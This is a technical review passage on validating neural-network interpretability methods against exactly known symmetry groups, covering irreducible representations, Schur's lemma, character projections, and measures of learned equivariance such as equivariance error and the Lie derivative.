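# Using domains with exactly known symmetry groups to validate interpretability methods

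## Why interpretability methods need a known answer, and what a symmetry group is

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained neural network. A network turns an input, such as an image or a list of atoms, into an output by passing it through layers of arithmetic. Each layer produces a long list of numbers called its activations. Engineers design the training procedure, but the procedure sets the weights that govern the arithmetic, so researchers have to work out afterwards what the activations mean. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the methods for doing this in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and consider whether understanding a model makes it safer.

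Interpretability methods describe a network, but there is rarely a known correct description to check their results against. A few domains partly avoid this problem. In finite groups, crystals, molecules and physical simulations, mathematics or physics determines the symmetries exactly, and those symmetries limit which descriptions could be correct.

### What the methods claim to find

A probe is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read some property from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the researcher concludes that the activations carry the property. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that these directions, called latents, match the concepts the first network uses. Circuit analysis is the search for the components, and the steps they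 carry out, by which a network computes something. Ablation removes a component or direction to see what the network then does worse, and researchers treat a decline as evidence that the network relied on the removed part.

As Barez and colleagues stress, a network does not necessarily use a property that a probe can decode, and a flexible enough probe may be computing the property itself. Ablation can make the opposite error and miss a part that the network does use, because networks often contain redundant pathways that can preserve behaviour when that part is removed.

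### Why checking them is hard

Several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed this on a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, the logical function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that each reproduced the function perfectly, and on average about 536 consistent ways of reading a circuit's neurons as logic gates. They also wrote down two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places where each might be running, using a standard causal test that swaps an intermediate value and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in a total of 159 placements.

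Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. These are toy networks, and large models trained on rich data might have fewer readings, but Méloux and colleagues reasonably reply that someone would have to show why.

SAEs have a similar problem. If a network's activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of directions, classical theory guarantees that a dictionary-learning method can recover those directions when they are close to perpendicular. Barez and colleagues think that language models probably violate this condition. They also report that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their latents.

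When many explanations are possible, people tend to keep the one that makes sense to them, which is a weak test. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In many settings, the latents' automated interpretability scores were close to those for trained models. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model but constrained the SAE's directions or activation patterns to random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Ordinary SAEs may still find real structure in a model, but such a score could hardly show whether they do.

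*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis found apparently significant brain activity. In the paper's equivalent example, a probe had some success at reading the sentiment of film reviews from a language model with random weights. The paper recommends comparing results with an untrained baseline, which is the same measurement made on the same architecture with random weights. It also calls this a low bar, because the comparison can't help researchers choose between two explanations that both beat the baseline.

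Numerical scores can also mislead. The usual score for a circuit is its faithfulness, meaning how closely the network's outputs match the originals when the experimenter replaces every signal outside the circuit. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared circuits of equal size from four automated search methods on four language-model tasks. In 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score agreed less often with the intact model's answers. This is partly because the replacement signals also feed into the circuit, so the score partly reflects how well the circuit copes with unnatural inputs.

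### Networks with the answer built in

One remedy is to build a test case whose workings are known from the start. *Tracr* (2023) compiles a human-readable program into the weights of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. But Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most weights in such a network are zero, and that it shows no superposition, in which a trained network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. They instead trained 86 transformers to contain a prescribed circuit, penalising any influence from components outside it. The weights look far more natural, but each model performs only one task and so has too few features to show superposition. Testing SAEs does not require a network at all. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generate artificial activations from 16,384 planted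 directions in a 768-dimensional space. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses these activations to check whether the usual SAE scores track real quality, which nobody can compute for a natural model. The activations are sums of directions by construction, as SAEs assume. An SAE that fails on them is unlikely to work on a real network, but success shows only that it works when that assumption holds.

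An exact symmetry is a different kind of known answer because it is a fact about the domain. Rotating a molecule in empty space doesn't change its energy, regardless of the size or training of the network that predicts it. A researcher can therefore train an ordinary network as usual and still have a known fact to check the interpretation against. A symmetry is a less complete answer than a compiled program, which specifies every step of the computation. It specifies only how quantities must change, or stay the same, when the input is transformed.

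### Groups, on the example of a square

A square card can be moved in eight ways that leave it exactly covering its own outline. Four are rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, which can be done without lifting the card from the table. These make up the group C4. The other four involve turning the card over, and are reflections across the vertical line, the horizontal line and the two diagonals. All eight together make up the group D4.

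Both are groups. A group is a set of transformations that can be composed and undone. Formally, as Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026), in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*, set it out, there are four conditions:

- Composing any two members gives another member. Two quarter turns make a half turn.
- When composing three in a row, it makes no difference which neighbouring pair one combines first.
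- One member, the identity, does nothing. Here it is the turn by 0 degrees.
- Every member has an inverse that undoes it. A turn by 270 degrees undoes a turn by 90 in the same direction.

The listed conditions allow order to matter, and it does in D4, though never in C4. If you turn the card a quarter turn anticlockwise and then flip it left to right, the top right corner ends up where it began. If you flip the card first and then turn it, the same corner ends up at the bottom left.

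C4 is a subgroup of D4, meaning a part of D4 that is itself a group. The four reflections do not form a subgroup, because they don't include the identity and composing any two of them gives a rotation.

An action is a rule for how a group's members transform a particular kind of object. D4 acts on the four corners of the card by rearranging them. It also acts on square grids of pixels, with each member transforming one image into another. If g is a member of the group and x is an image, gx is the transformed image.

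The orbit of x is everything the group can turn x into. A block capital F in the middle of the grid has four images in its orbit under C4 and eight under D4, because a mirror-image F is not a rotated F. A capital H looks the same after a half turn, a left-right flip or a top-bottom flip, so its orbit under either group has two members, the upright H and the H on its side. The orbit of a plus sign contains only the plus sign.

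Let f be any function of the image, from a simple measurement to a whole neural network. We call f invariant if its output stays the same when the input is transformed, so that f(gx) = f(x) for every g in the group. For example, the number of black pixels is invariant under all of D4. We call f equivariant if its output transforms in a fixed way, so that f(gx) = ρ(g)f(x), where ρ(g) is the effect of g on outputs. For example, the position of an image's single darkest pixel, measured from the centre, is equivariant. A quarter turn anticlockwise moves the point (x, y) to (−y, x), and the reported position changes by the same rule.

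If ρ assigns a matrix to each group element in a way that respects composition, it is called a representation of the group. Its smallest building blocks, the irreducible representations, make precise predictions about a network possible. Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which every ρ(g) leaves the output unchanged. Whether a function is invariant can depend on the group. For example, let f return +1 for an F in any of its four rotations and −1 for a mirrored F. This function is invariant under C4 but only equivariant under D4, because each reflection flips the sign.

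### Where exact symmetries occur

Finite groups provide the most controlled test. A researcher gives a network two elements of a group such as D4, encoded as arbitrary symbols, and trains it to output their composition. The group's finite multiplication table gives the correct output for every pair. The simplest case is adding hours on a clock face.

A wallpaper pattern that extends forever looks the same after a shift by one full repeat, and some also look the same after certain rotations or reflections. The symmetries of any such pattern form one of exactly 17 wallpaper groups. For three-dimensional crystals, there are 230 corresponding groups, called space groups.

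Molecules introduce a continuous group, O(3), which consists of all rotations and reflections of three-dimensional space about a point. In matrix terms, these are the three-by-three matrices R for which RᵀR is the identity. The rotations alone form a subgroup, SO(3). A molecule's energy is invariant under O(3), provided no external field singles out a direction. The forces on its atoms are equivariant, so when the molecule rotates, the force vectors rotate with it.

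Physical laws generalise the same idea. Newton's second law says that a body's acceleration is the sum of the forces on it divided by its mass. Lippmann and Hamprecht treat the law as a function from forces to acceleration and check its rotational symmetry in one line. If a rotation R turns every force F into RF, the sum of the forces is also multiplied by R, and so is the acceleration. Many laws are also unchanged by translation, because they depend on the bodies' relative positions and not on the choice of origin.

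### Symmetry of the inputs, of the answer, and of the network

The word "symmetry" covers three different things in this setting, and much depends on keeping them apart.

A symmetry of the inputs is a property of the data. It means that transforming any input gives another valid input. A stricter definition also requires the transformed input to be equally likely to occur. Microscope photographs are usually symmetric under rotation because a slide has no right way up, but street photographs are not.

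A symmetry of the correct answer is a property of the task, not of the input data. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, built a set of images containing simple shapes in various positions and orientations, and posed four types of question about them. The answer to "Is there a triangle?" is rotation-invariant, but the answers to "Is there a triangle in this corner?" and to a question about which way the triangle points are not. Similarly, if a database stores every molecule in one standard pose, its inputs have no rotational symmetry, but the energy it records for each molecule is still rotation-invariant.

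A network's learned symmetry is a property of its weights, and neither the data nor the task guarantees it. Some architectures have equivariance built in, but an ordinary network has to learn the same pattern separately in many orientations. Lippmann and Hamprecht show how easily standard components break equivariance. Most networks use an operation such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Applying ReLU to the vector (1, 1) and then rotating it by a half turn gives (−1, −1), but rotating first and then applying ReLU gives (0, 0). Training may or may not restore equivariance. Erdogan and Lucic compared three networks on their shape images and found that the networks' activations differed in how nearly invariant they were. In all three, however, a fitted linear map could predict most of how the activations changed when the image was rotated.

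We can know the symmetries of the inputs and of the answer before training starts, but we have to measure the network's own symmetry. A test that ignores this difference can give the wrong result. Suppose an SAE trained on one of these networks returns four separate latents for a triangle, one for each quarter turn. If the network never learned that a rotated triangle is still a triangle, four latents may be exactly the right description of it. They would still look like a failure of the method when judged against the task, where the answer is "triangle" for all four rotations.

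## What a known group predicts about a network's activations

Suppose a network has learned a symmetry in the simplest way, so that transforming the input multiplies a layer's activations by a matrix. If ψ(x) stands for the layer's activations on input x, the assumption is that

ψ(gx) = ρ(g)ψ(x)

for every input x and every g in the group, where ρ is a representation of the group. A trained network need not satisfy this equation. When it does, group theory predicts a good deal about the activations before anyone looks at them.

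### Splitting the activations into irreps

If every group element maps a subspace into itself, the group's action on that subspace is also a representation. An irreducible representation, or irrep, has no such subspace except the zero subspace and the whole space. Every representation of the groups treated here is a sum of irreps, so a suitable change of basis makes all the matrices ρ(g) block-diagonal at once, with one irrep in each block. Gibson, Tubbenhauer and Williamson (2024) point out in *Equivariant neural networks and piecewise linear representation theory* that this change of basis generalises the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into pure frequencies.

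The group determines the list of possible irreps. Over the complex numbers, each irrep of C4 turns a quarter turn into multiplication by a single number z. Four quarter turns restore the input, so z⁴ = 1 and z must be 1, i, −1 or −i. Activations are real numbers, so i and −i always occur together, as one two-dimensional real irrep in which a quarter turn rotates a plane by 90 degrees. Real activations can therefore respond to a quarter turn in three basic ways: stay the same, flip sign or rotate in a plane.

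Characters separate these parts. The character of a representation, χ(g), is the trace of ρ(g), meaning the sum of the entries on its diagonal. The trace is the same in every basis, so it identifies an irrep even when the activations come in a jumbled basis. The part of the activations that transforms as the irrep α is

P_α ψ(x) = (d_α / |G|) Σ_g χ_α(g⁻¹) ρ(g)ψ(x),

where d_α is the irrep's dimension, |G| is the number of elements in the group, and the sum runs over all of them. The formula works because contributions from different irreps cancel over the whole group. The weighted sum multiplies every α block by 1 and every other block by 0. For a continuous group such as O(3), an average over all rotations and reflections replaces the sum.

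A researcher can apply this formula without knowing ρ. Because ρ(g)ψ(x) equals ψ(gx), they can run the network on every transformed copy of the input and take the weighted sum of the activations. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (Domina, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) proves that the squared norms of the parts, averaged over the orbit, then add up to the average squared norm of the activations, even for a layer where no ρ exists. This result is the basis of the character projection, which gives each irrep's share of a layer's activation norm.

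### A worked example on a square

A network might have four neurons, one for each corner of a square in order around it, with a quarter turn of the input moving each activation to the next corner. If the activations on some input are (5, 1, 3, 1), then one, two and three quarter turns give (1, 5, 1, 3), (3, 1, 5, 1) and (1, 3, 1, 5).

For the irrep with z = 1, every character is 1, so the formula averages the four vectors. For z = −1, the characters are 1, −1, 1, −1, so the formula adds the first and third vectors, subtracts the other two and divides by 4. For the pair i and −i, the two sets of characters add up to 2, 0, −2, 0, so the formula gives half the difference between the original vector and its half turn.

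| Part | Effect of a quarter turn | Activations | Squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | None | (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5) | 25 |
| Alternating | Flips the sign | (1.5, −1.5, 1.5, −1.5) | 9 |
| Remainder | Turns like an arrow | (1, 0, −1, 0) | 2 |

The three parts sum to (5, 1, 3, 1), and their squared norms sum to that vector's squared norm, 25 + 1 + 9 + 1 = 36. Turning the input changes the alternating part and the remainder but leaves all three norms unchanged.

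Characters also give the number of copies of each irrep α in ρ, which is the average over the group of χ_ρ(g) times the complex conjugate of χ_α(g). Here the matrix for the identity has trace 4, and the other three have trace 0, because those rotations leave no corner in place. The average is therefore 4/4 = 1 for each of the four complex irreps.

### What a readout can use

Many networks end with a linear readout, a matrix T that turns activations into the output. If the output transforms by its own representation ρ′, an equivariant readout must satisfy Tρ(g) = ρ′(g)T. By Schur's lemma, which *Piecewise Linear Equivariant Maps for Compact Groups* (2026) states for real irreps, an equivariant linear map from one irrep to another is either zero or an isomorphism, and it can be an isomorphism only if the two irreps are the same up to a change of basis.

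To prove this, suppose T sends a vector v to zero. Then Tρ(g)v = ρ′(g)Tv = 0, so T also sends every transformed copy of v to zero. The vectors that T sends to zero therefore form a subspace that the group maps to itself, and in an irrep the only such subspaces are the whole space and the zero vector alone. The same reasoning applies to the set of vectors that T can produce, so a nonzero T must be invertible.

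An equivariant linear readout cannot mix different irreps. On the square, a readout that gives the same number for all four rotations of every input must weight the four corners equally. Its output then depends only on the constant part, because the alternating part and the remainder each sum to zero. A readout that outputs a direction can use only the remainder, even though that part has just 2 of the 36 units of squared norm.

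Even a linear readout that is not equivariant can't put an irrep into the output if the activations contain none of it. This is because the projection formula is a weighted sum over transformed inputs, so applying a fixed matrix before or after it gives the same result. Domina and colleagues accordingly describe the readout of their atomistic model as a filter that can change the size of the components it receives but can't create new ones.

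Nonlinear steps are less restricted. Squaring each entry of the remainder (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (1, 0, 1, 0), which is the sum of a constant part and an alternating part. *Graded Representation Theory of Equivariant Neural Networks* (Shayestehfar, 2026) gives a similar example for permutations of three coordinates. If the coordinates of x add up to zero, x has no constant part, but squaring each coordinate produces a constant part equal to ‖x‖²/3 in every coordinate.

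Some conversions remain impossible. A half turn leaves alternating features unchanged, so it also leaves any function of them unchanged. But a half turn reverses every arrow, and only the zero arrow equals its own reverse. An equivariant function from alternating features alone to arrows, however nonlinear, can therefore output only zero. Gibson and colleagues proved the general criterion for finite groups and piecewise-linear maps, the kind that ReLU produces. A nonzero equivariant map of this kind exists from one irrep to another exactly when every group element that leaves all vectors of the first unchanged also leaves all vectors of the second unchanged.

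A conversion that the group permits may still not occur. Shayestehfar shows that the linear maps around the nonlinearity may miss it, or the nonlinearity may suppress it. In an example with eightfold rotations, ReLU removes the simplest permitted interaction, and adding a bias restores it. A missing permitted irrep is therefore only weak evidence of an error, but if a forbidden irrep appears, something is wrong.

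### When the activations have an action at all

All of this assumed that some ρ exists. Sun (2026), in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, gives the exact condition for an action on the activations, linear or not, to exist. If two inputs have the same activations, they must still have the same activations after the transformation, so ψ(x₁) = ψ(x₂) must imply ψ(gx₁) = ψ(gx₂). The condition is necessary because ρ(g) depends only on the activations and cannot map one vector to two different results. When the condition holds, the action also respects composition, because ρ(g)ρ(h)ψ(x) = ρ(g)ψ(hx) = ψ(ghx).

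Sun's simplest counterexample is a layer that receives two numbers (u, v) and keeps only u. It maps (1, 2) and (1, 3) to the same activation. Swapping the two numbers gives (2, 1) and (3, 1), which the layer maps to different activations, so no action on its activations can reproduce the swap. A probe would still read u from this layer perfectly, so being able to read a property from a layer doesn't show that the layer also encodes how that property transforms.

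For a linear layer, a suitable matrix exists exactly when every input that the layer maps to zero still maps to zero after being transformed. The layer can discard information as long as the transformation doesn't move that information into a part of the input that the layer keeps.

A group's action on activations can also be nonlinear. If a layer computes ψ(x) = eˣ, then flipping the sign of x turns the activation y into 1/y, which is a valid action that no matrix can perform.

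In real networks, the condition holds only roughly. Sun took pairs of images whose outputs in a frozen vision network were among the closest 1 percent of all pairs, and rotated the hue of both images by the same amount. Across four networks, 25 to 46 percent of these pairs stayed within the same distance, which is far more than the 1 percent expected by chance but still a minority.

An equivariant output also doesn't guarantee equivariant layers. Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, give a two-layer network whose first layer keeps one of two coordinates and whose second layer multiplies by zero. The output is constant, so it is invariant under swapping the coordinates, but the first layer has no action for the same reason as in Sun's example. They also describe a more natural case. If an important feature appears in several orientations in every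 image, a network can detect it in just one orientation and still give the right answer on all the rotated images. For two-layer ReLU networks with invertible weight matrices, they prove that an equivariant output forces equivariant layers, but they could not settle the general case.

### Which representation a network learns

Ali, Liò and Vicary (2025), in *Algebraic Priors for Approximately Equivariant Networks*, show that one candidate, the regular representation, is hard to avoid. The regular representation of a finite group has one basis vector per group element, and the group permutes these vectors as it permutes its own elements by multiplication. For example, C4 permutes the four corners of the square in this way. Over the complex numbers, the regular representation contains each irrep as many times as that irrep's dimension.

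If an input's |G| transformed copies are all different and an equivariant layer maps them to |G| linearly independent activation vectors, the group permutes these vectors just as it permutes its own elements. Their span is therefore a copy of the regular representation. If the layer is equivariant only to within an error ε, the copy is accurate to within ε√|G|/σ, where σ is small when the vectors are nearly linearly dependent. Ali and colleagues prove that, for networks made of smooth (analytic) functions and trained by gradient descent, the vectors are independent with probability 1 unless the architecture makes this impossible. Each additional orbit whose activation vectors span a subspace independent of the others adds another copy of the regular representation.

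Their experiments mostly agree with this. They trained networks with extra loss terms that rewarded a linear action on one layer, and the matrices were learned during training. One network reconstructed handwritten digits, with D3, the six symmetries of an equilateral triangle, acting on an 18-dimensional layer. The three irreps of D3, of dimensions 1, 1 and 2, appeared about 3, 3 and 6 times, which matches three copies of the regular representation. An image classifier with C4 acting on a 16-dimensional layer learned exactly four copies in three of five runs. But when the matrices started close to the identity, the trivial irrep, in which nothing changes, appeared more often than the regular representation predicts. The result therefore depends on the starting point, and it might also differ in a network trained without the extra loss terms.

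The theorem's error bound also becomes too loose to be useful when σ is tiny, and training for invariance pushes σ towards zero. To test whether anything usable remains, Ali and colleagues penalised an encoder for any difference in how it represented rotated copies of an image. They then subtracted each orbit's average activation and trained a linear probe to identify the rotation from what was left. The probe was right 60.6 percent of the time, against 25 percent by chance. A probe that finds orientation in a supposedly invariant layer may therefore be correct.

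### Checks on an interpretability method

If a layer carries a linear action, a correct description of it has to pass several tests.

If an SAE's dictionary contains a direction d₁, it should also contain the other directions ρ(g)d₁ in the orbit of d₁. Suppose the SAE decomposes ψ(x) as 2d₁ + 3d₂, where d₂ is also in the dictionary. Then ψ(gx) = 2ρ(g)d₁ + 3ρ(g)d₂, so the transformed directions describe the transformed input just as sparsely.

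The requirement is stricter for single neurons in a ReLU network, because Bökman and Kahl show that ReLU is compatible only with matrices that permute the neurons and rescale them by positive factors. In a network that is equivariant layer by layer, the group therefore permutes the neurons. Each set of neurons that trade places corresponds to the cosets of some subgroup, which are the equal-sized parts into which that subgroup divides the group. Bökman and Kahl trained an image classifier with a penalty for changing its output when the image was flipped left to right. Each filter in its first layer was nearly mirror-symmetric or nearly the mirror image of another filter. When they trained on flipped images without the penalty, the paired filters mirrored each other less closely.

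*Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) applies the same reasoning to explanations of a classifier's output. If the classifier is invariant, a saliency map, which marks the parts of the input that mattered, should move with the input, and a list of the concepts present should not change. The paper's score is the average similarity, over the group, between the explanation a method gives and the one symmetry requires, and a perfect score is 1. Several popular methods scored below 1 on exactly invariant models. Gradient SHAP, which compares the input with random baselines, gave clearly different maps for two shifted copies of a T-shirt image, although the model assigned both the same probability.

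The symmetry group restricts which irreps can appear in the network's output. An energy may contain only the trivial irrep, and the force on an atom only the vector irrep. By Schur's lemma, a vector feature cannot contribute to an invariant output through an equivariant linear readout. A circuit diagram that shows such a contribution must be wrong, unless there is a nonlinear step between the feature and the output.

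Some quantities must be zero on symmetric inputs. If a transformation h leaves x unchanged, then ψ(x) = ψ(hx) = ρ(h)ψ(x), so h must leave the activations unchanged. A half turn leaves the capital letter H unchanged but reverses any arrow-like part of the activations, so that part must be zero. Similarly, any pseudoscalar, a number that flips sign under mirror reflection, must be zero for a molecule that is its own mirror image.

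This argument can rule out irreps for an entire layer. A single bond between two atoms, treated as a vector, is unchanged by reflection in any plane that contains it, so a layer that processes one bond at a time cannot compute a pseudoscalar. Any two vectors also lie in a common plane, so a pseudoscalar requires at least three. Domina and colleagues derived this minimum and found none of the forbidden irreps in the part of their model that handles bonds separately, even after training the model to predict a pseudoscalar.

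A known symmetry group also provides exact labels for training probes. Comparing an input x with gx for each transformation g in the group shows which transformations leave x unchanged, and a formula can give a molecule's handedness. Researchers can generate as many labels as they need without human annotators, and because the labels are exact, any wrong answer is due to the probe or the network.

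However, a method can pass the explanation test by construction. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that averaging a method's explanations over the whole group makes them perfectly invariant. This is useful in practice, but passing the test this way is not evidence that the original method found anything real.

### What to do when a check fails

A check can fail because the method is wrong or because the network's activations don't respect the symmetry. Measuring the raw activations first, on the same layer and orbits, distinguishes the two cases. If the activations respect the symmetry but the method's output does not, the method is at fault. The failure is not evidence against the method if the activations themselves break the symmetry, since the method may be describing the network correctly.

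If a layer's activations are identical for all four orientations of a triangle, an SAE with a separate latent for each quarter turn adds a distinction that is not in the activations.

The measurement has to cover whatever quantity the interpretability method reads, so measuring the network's output instead of its activations is not enough. Crabbé and van der Schaar followed a classifier that stayed almost invariant throughout training while its gradients, which many saliency methods use, lost their equivariance. This can happen because even a very small variation in the output can have a large gradient if it occurs over a short enough distance.

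Nobody knows ρ(g) for a hidden layer in advance, so researchers usually fit a matrix that predicts ψ(gx) from ψ(x). Sun gives two possible reasons for a poor fit. The layer may have discarded information that the transformation needs, or the true relation may not be linear. For example, if a layer keeps u and the transformation requires (u² − 1)/√2, the layer has the necessary information, but no linear map can produce that value from u. A network's activations may therefore reflect the symmetry even when the linear fit is poor.

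Most real models are only approximately invariant. Crabbé and van der Schaar warn against assuming that an interpretability method's asymmetry grows linearly with the model's. A method that is robust on an exactly invariant model can fail badly when the model's invariance is slightly imperfect.

### What the group leaves open

The group determines which irreps are possible, but not which of them a layer uses. A hidden layer that discards all orientation information and one that keeps all of it can both lead to the same invariant output. The task adds some constraints. For example, a network that predicts forces through a linear readout must have the vector irrep in its last hidden layer, since the readout cannot create it.

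The group also doesn't fix the number of copies, apart from the lower bound that Ali and colleagues prove under their conditions. Nor does it fix the basis within repeated copies, because an equivariant map can mix copies of the same irrep, although Schur's lemma rules out mixing different irreps. In the 16-dimensional layer with four copies of the regular representation of C4, an arbitrary change of basis has 16 × 16 = 256 free numbers. Requiring it to commute with the group reduces these to 64, so many different descriptions remain equally compatible with the symmetry.

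ReLU restricts how individual neurons can transform, because it commutes only with permutations and positive rescalings of them. This restriction comes from the nonlinearity rather than the group, and it does not apply to directions that combine many neurons.

A known symmetry group constrains the choice of invariant features least, and these are often the ones researchers most want to identify. Every rotation and reflection leaves the numbers of carbon and oxygen atoms in a molecule unchanged, along with their sum and difference. A dictionary that contains the two counts and one that contains their sum and difference therefore both pass every check in this section.

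## Measuring how much symmetry a network has learned

A researcher has to know how well a network respects a symmetry before attributing a broken symmetry to the interpretability method. Every measure of this involves running the network on transformed inputs. The measures differ in what they compare and in how much the researcher must already know about how the activations should transform.

### Equivariance error

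Take a model f whose output should transform by a known representation ρ_α. The researcher applies every group element g to an input x, runs the model on each result, and then undoes the transformation by applying ρ_α(g⁻¹) to the output. If the model is exactly equivariant, all the back-transformed outputs are the same. The equivariance error that Domina and colleagues use is the standard deviation of these outputs,

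A_α(f, x) = √( ⟨‖f(gx)‖²⟩ − ‖⟨ρ_α(g⁻¹) f(gx)⟩‖² ),

where angle brackets stand for the average over the group. The first term is the average squared size of the outputs. The second is the squared size of the average back-transformed output, which is smaller when the outputs disagree and partly cancel. The error does not depend on the orientation in which x happens to start, and adding an exactly equivariant function to f leaves it unchanged.

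Suppose a model's output should be a number that is invariant under C4, but the model gives 11, 11, 11 and 7 for the four rotations of an image. The correct ρ_α leaves the output unchanged, so the four numbers can be averaged directly. The average square is 103 and the average output is 10, so A = √(103 − 100) ≈ 1.73.

Comparing only the original image with its first quarter turn would have shown no asymmetry. *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (2025) points out that many earlier measures effectively rely on two samples per input. The paper instead estimates the variance from as many samples as a stable result requires and expresses it as a percentage of the model's loss. Suppose the loss in the example is squared error and the correct answer is 9. All four predictions are off by 2, so the average loss is 4. The average prediction, 10, is off by 1, which accounts for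 1 of the 4 units. The other 3 are the variance, A². Asymmetry therefore causes 75 percent of the loss, and averaging the predictions over the four rotations would remove that part.

The equivariance error requires a known ρ_α, so it suits a model's outputs better than its hidden layers. It also measures the size of a violation but not its form.

### Character projection

The character projection needs no ρ for the layer. If t stands for any layer's activations, then

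B_α(t, x) = d_α² ⟨ ‖⟨χ_α(h⁻¹) t(hgx)⟩_h‖² ⟩_g.

The inner average over h applies the projection formula from the previous section, and the outer average over g is the mean squared norm of the result over the whole orbit. The same four outputs split as follows.

| Rotation | Output | Constant part | Alternating part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 11 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 90° | 11 | 10 | −1 | 2 |
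| 180° | 11 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 270° | 7 | 10 | −1 | −2 |
| Average square | 103 | 100 | 1 | 2 |

The bottom row contains the character projections, which are 97.1, 1.0 and 1.9 percent of the total. The two unwanted parts add up to 3, which is A² again, but the researcher can now also see that most of the violation has the symmetry of an arrow.

The two measures can disagree for outputs with several components, because such an output can consist entirely of the correct irrep and still transform wrongly. For example, a model that should return its input arrow might double the horizontal coordinate. For the arrow (1, 0) and its three rotations, it returns (2, 0), (0, 1), (−2, 0) and (0, −1). A half turn reverses every output, so the character projection assigns 100 percent to the arrow irrep. But the back-transformed outputs are (2, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0), so A is √(2.5 − 2.25) = 0.5. An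 output that transforms correctly always lies entirely in the correct irrep, because Domina and colleagues prove that the norm outside that irrep never exceeds A.

### Averaging over infinitely many rotations

The average over O(3), called the Haar average, is an integral that gives every orientation equal weight. Three angles specify a rotation, two for a direction on a sphere and one for a turn about that direction. Domina and colleagues average over the directions with a Lebedev grid, a set of points and weights designed to average smooth functions on a sphere, and over the turns with equally spaced angles. They repeat the calculation on the inverted input to cover the reflections.

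This finite grid provably gives exact results if the model's response contains no angular detail finer than some order L. The Lebedev grid must be exact up to degree 2L, and there must be at least 2L + 1 turns. With L = 8, for example, a grid of 110 directions is enough, so the average takes 110 × 17 × 2 = 3,740 runs of the model per input.

B_α can be computed for every irrep from one model run per grid point. The original formula evaluates the model on every composition hg, which would take far more runs, but an equivalent version moves the composition into the character, as χ_α(g₁g₂⁻¹). For a rotation by angle ω, the character is 1 for a scalar and 1 + 2 cos ω for a vector.

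An unconstrained network may not have a limit L, and detail too fine for the grid corrupts the result. It is therefore sensible to refine the grid until the result stops changing.

Some groups have no such average. The Lorentz group of special relativity contains rotations and boosts, which change the viewpoint to that of an observer moving at a different speed. Boosts have no maximum size when measured on a scale where successive boosts in the same direction add, and equal weights over an infinite range cannot sum to 1. Domina and colleagues note that their measures would then need a restricted or task-dependent sample of transformations. The result depends on that choice, since a network could look symmetric for slow boosts and fail badly for fast ones.

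### Locating the layer that breaks equivariance

A different approach is to transform the input by an infinitesimal amount. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, considered transformations g_t that grow smoothly with t, such as a rotation by angle t. The Lie derivative is the rate at which the back-transformed output starts to change:

𝓛f(x) = d/dt [ρ(g_t)⁻¹ f(g_t x)] at t = 0.

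The Lie derivative of an equivariant function is zero. "The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance" defines local equivariance error as the squared norm of this derivative, averaged over a dataset and divided by the number of output components.

The advantage of a derivative is that it obeys a chain rule. For a layer h followed by a layer f,

𝓛(f∘h)(x) = (𝓛f)(h(x)) + J_f 𝓛h(x),

where the matrix J_f describes how f responds to small changes in its input. Applied to a whole network, this makes the final error a sum with one term per layer. Each term is the layer's own violation, magnified or shrunk by the layers after it. The terms are vectors and can cancel, so their sizes need not add up to the size of the total.

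Gruver and colleagues applied this measure to image classifiers and traced most of the error to aliasing. Detail too fine for the pixel grid appears as a false coarse pattern, which moves by the wrong amount when the image shifts. In convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, much of the error came from downsampling and from nonlinear steps such as ReLU, which create new fine detail. In vision transformers, the largest contribution came from the first step, which cuts the image into patches. Tests that shift an image by whole pixels don't detect this effect.

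Gruver and colleagues found that, across 410 classifiers, more accurate models tended to be more equivariant. Convolutional networks did not differ significantly in equivariance from other models of the same accuracy, although convolution is designed largely to provide translation equivariance.

The Lie derivative covers only transformations that can be reached continuously from the identity, so it cannot test reflections, or C4 on its own. Domina and colleagues describe it as complementary to the character projection, since it shows where a network breaks equivariance, while the character projection shows which irreps are present. The Lie derivative also requires an assumption about how each hidden layer should transform.

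### Measuring without knowing the action

Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, tried to drop that assumption. Let Y be a layer's activations on a random input and Y′ its activations on the transformed input. If the layer is equivariant, then Y′ = ρ(g)Y, and since ρ(g) has an inverse, Y and Y′ determine each other exactly. Their test is the normalised mutual information,

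NMI = 2I(Y; Y′) / (H(Y) + H(Y′)),

where the entropy H is the average number of bits needed to specify a variable, and the mutual information I is the number of bits that one variable reveals about the other. The score is 1 when each determines the other, and anything lower rules out equivariance.

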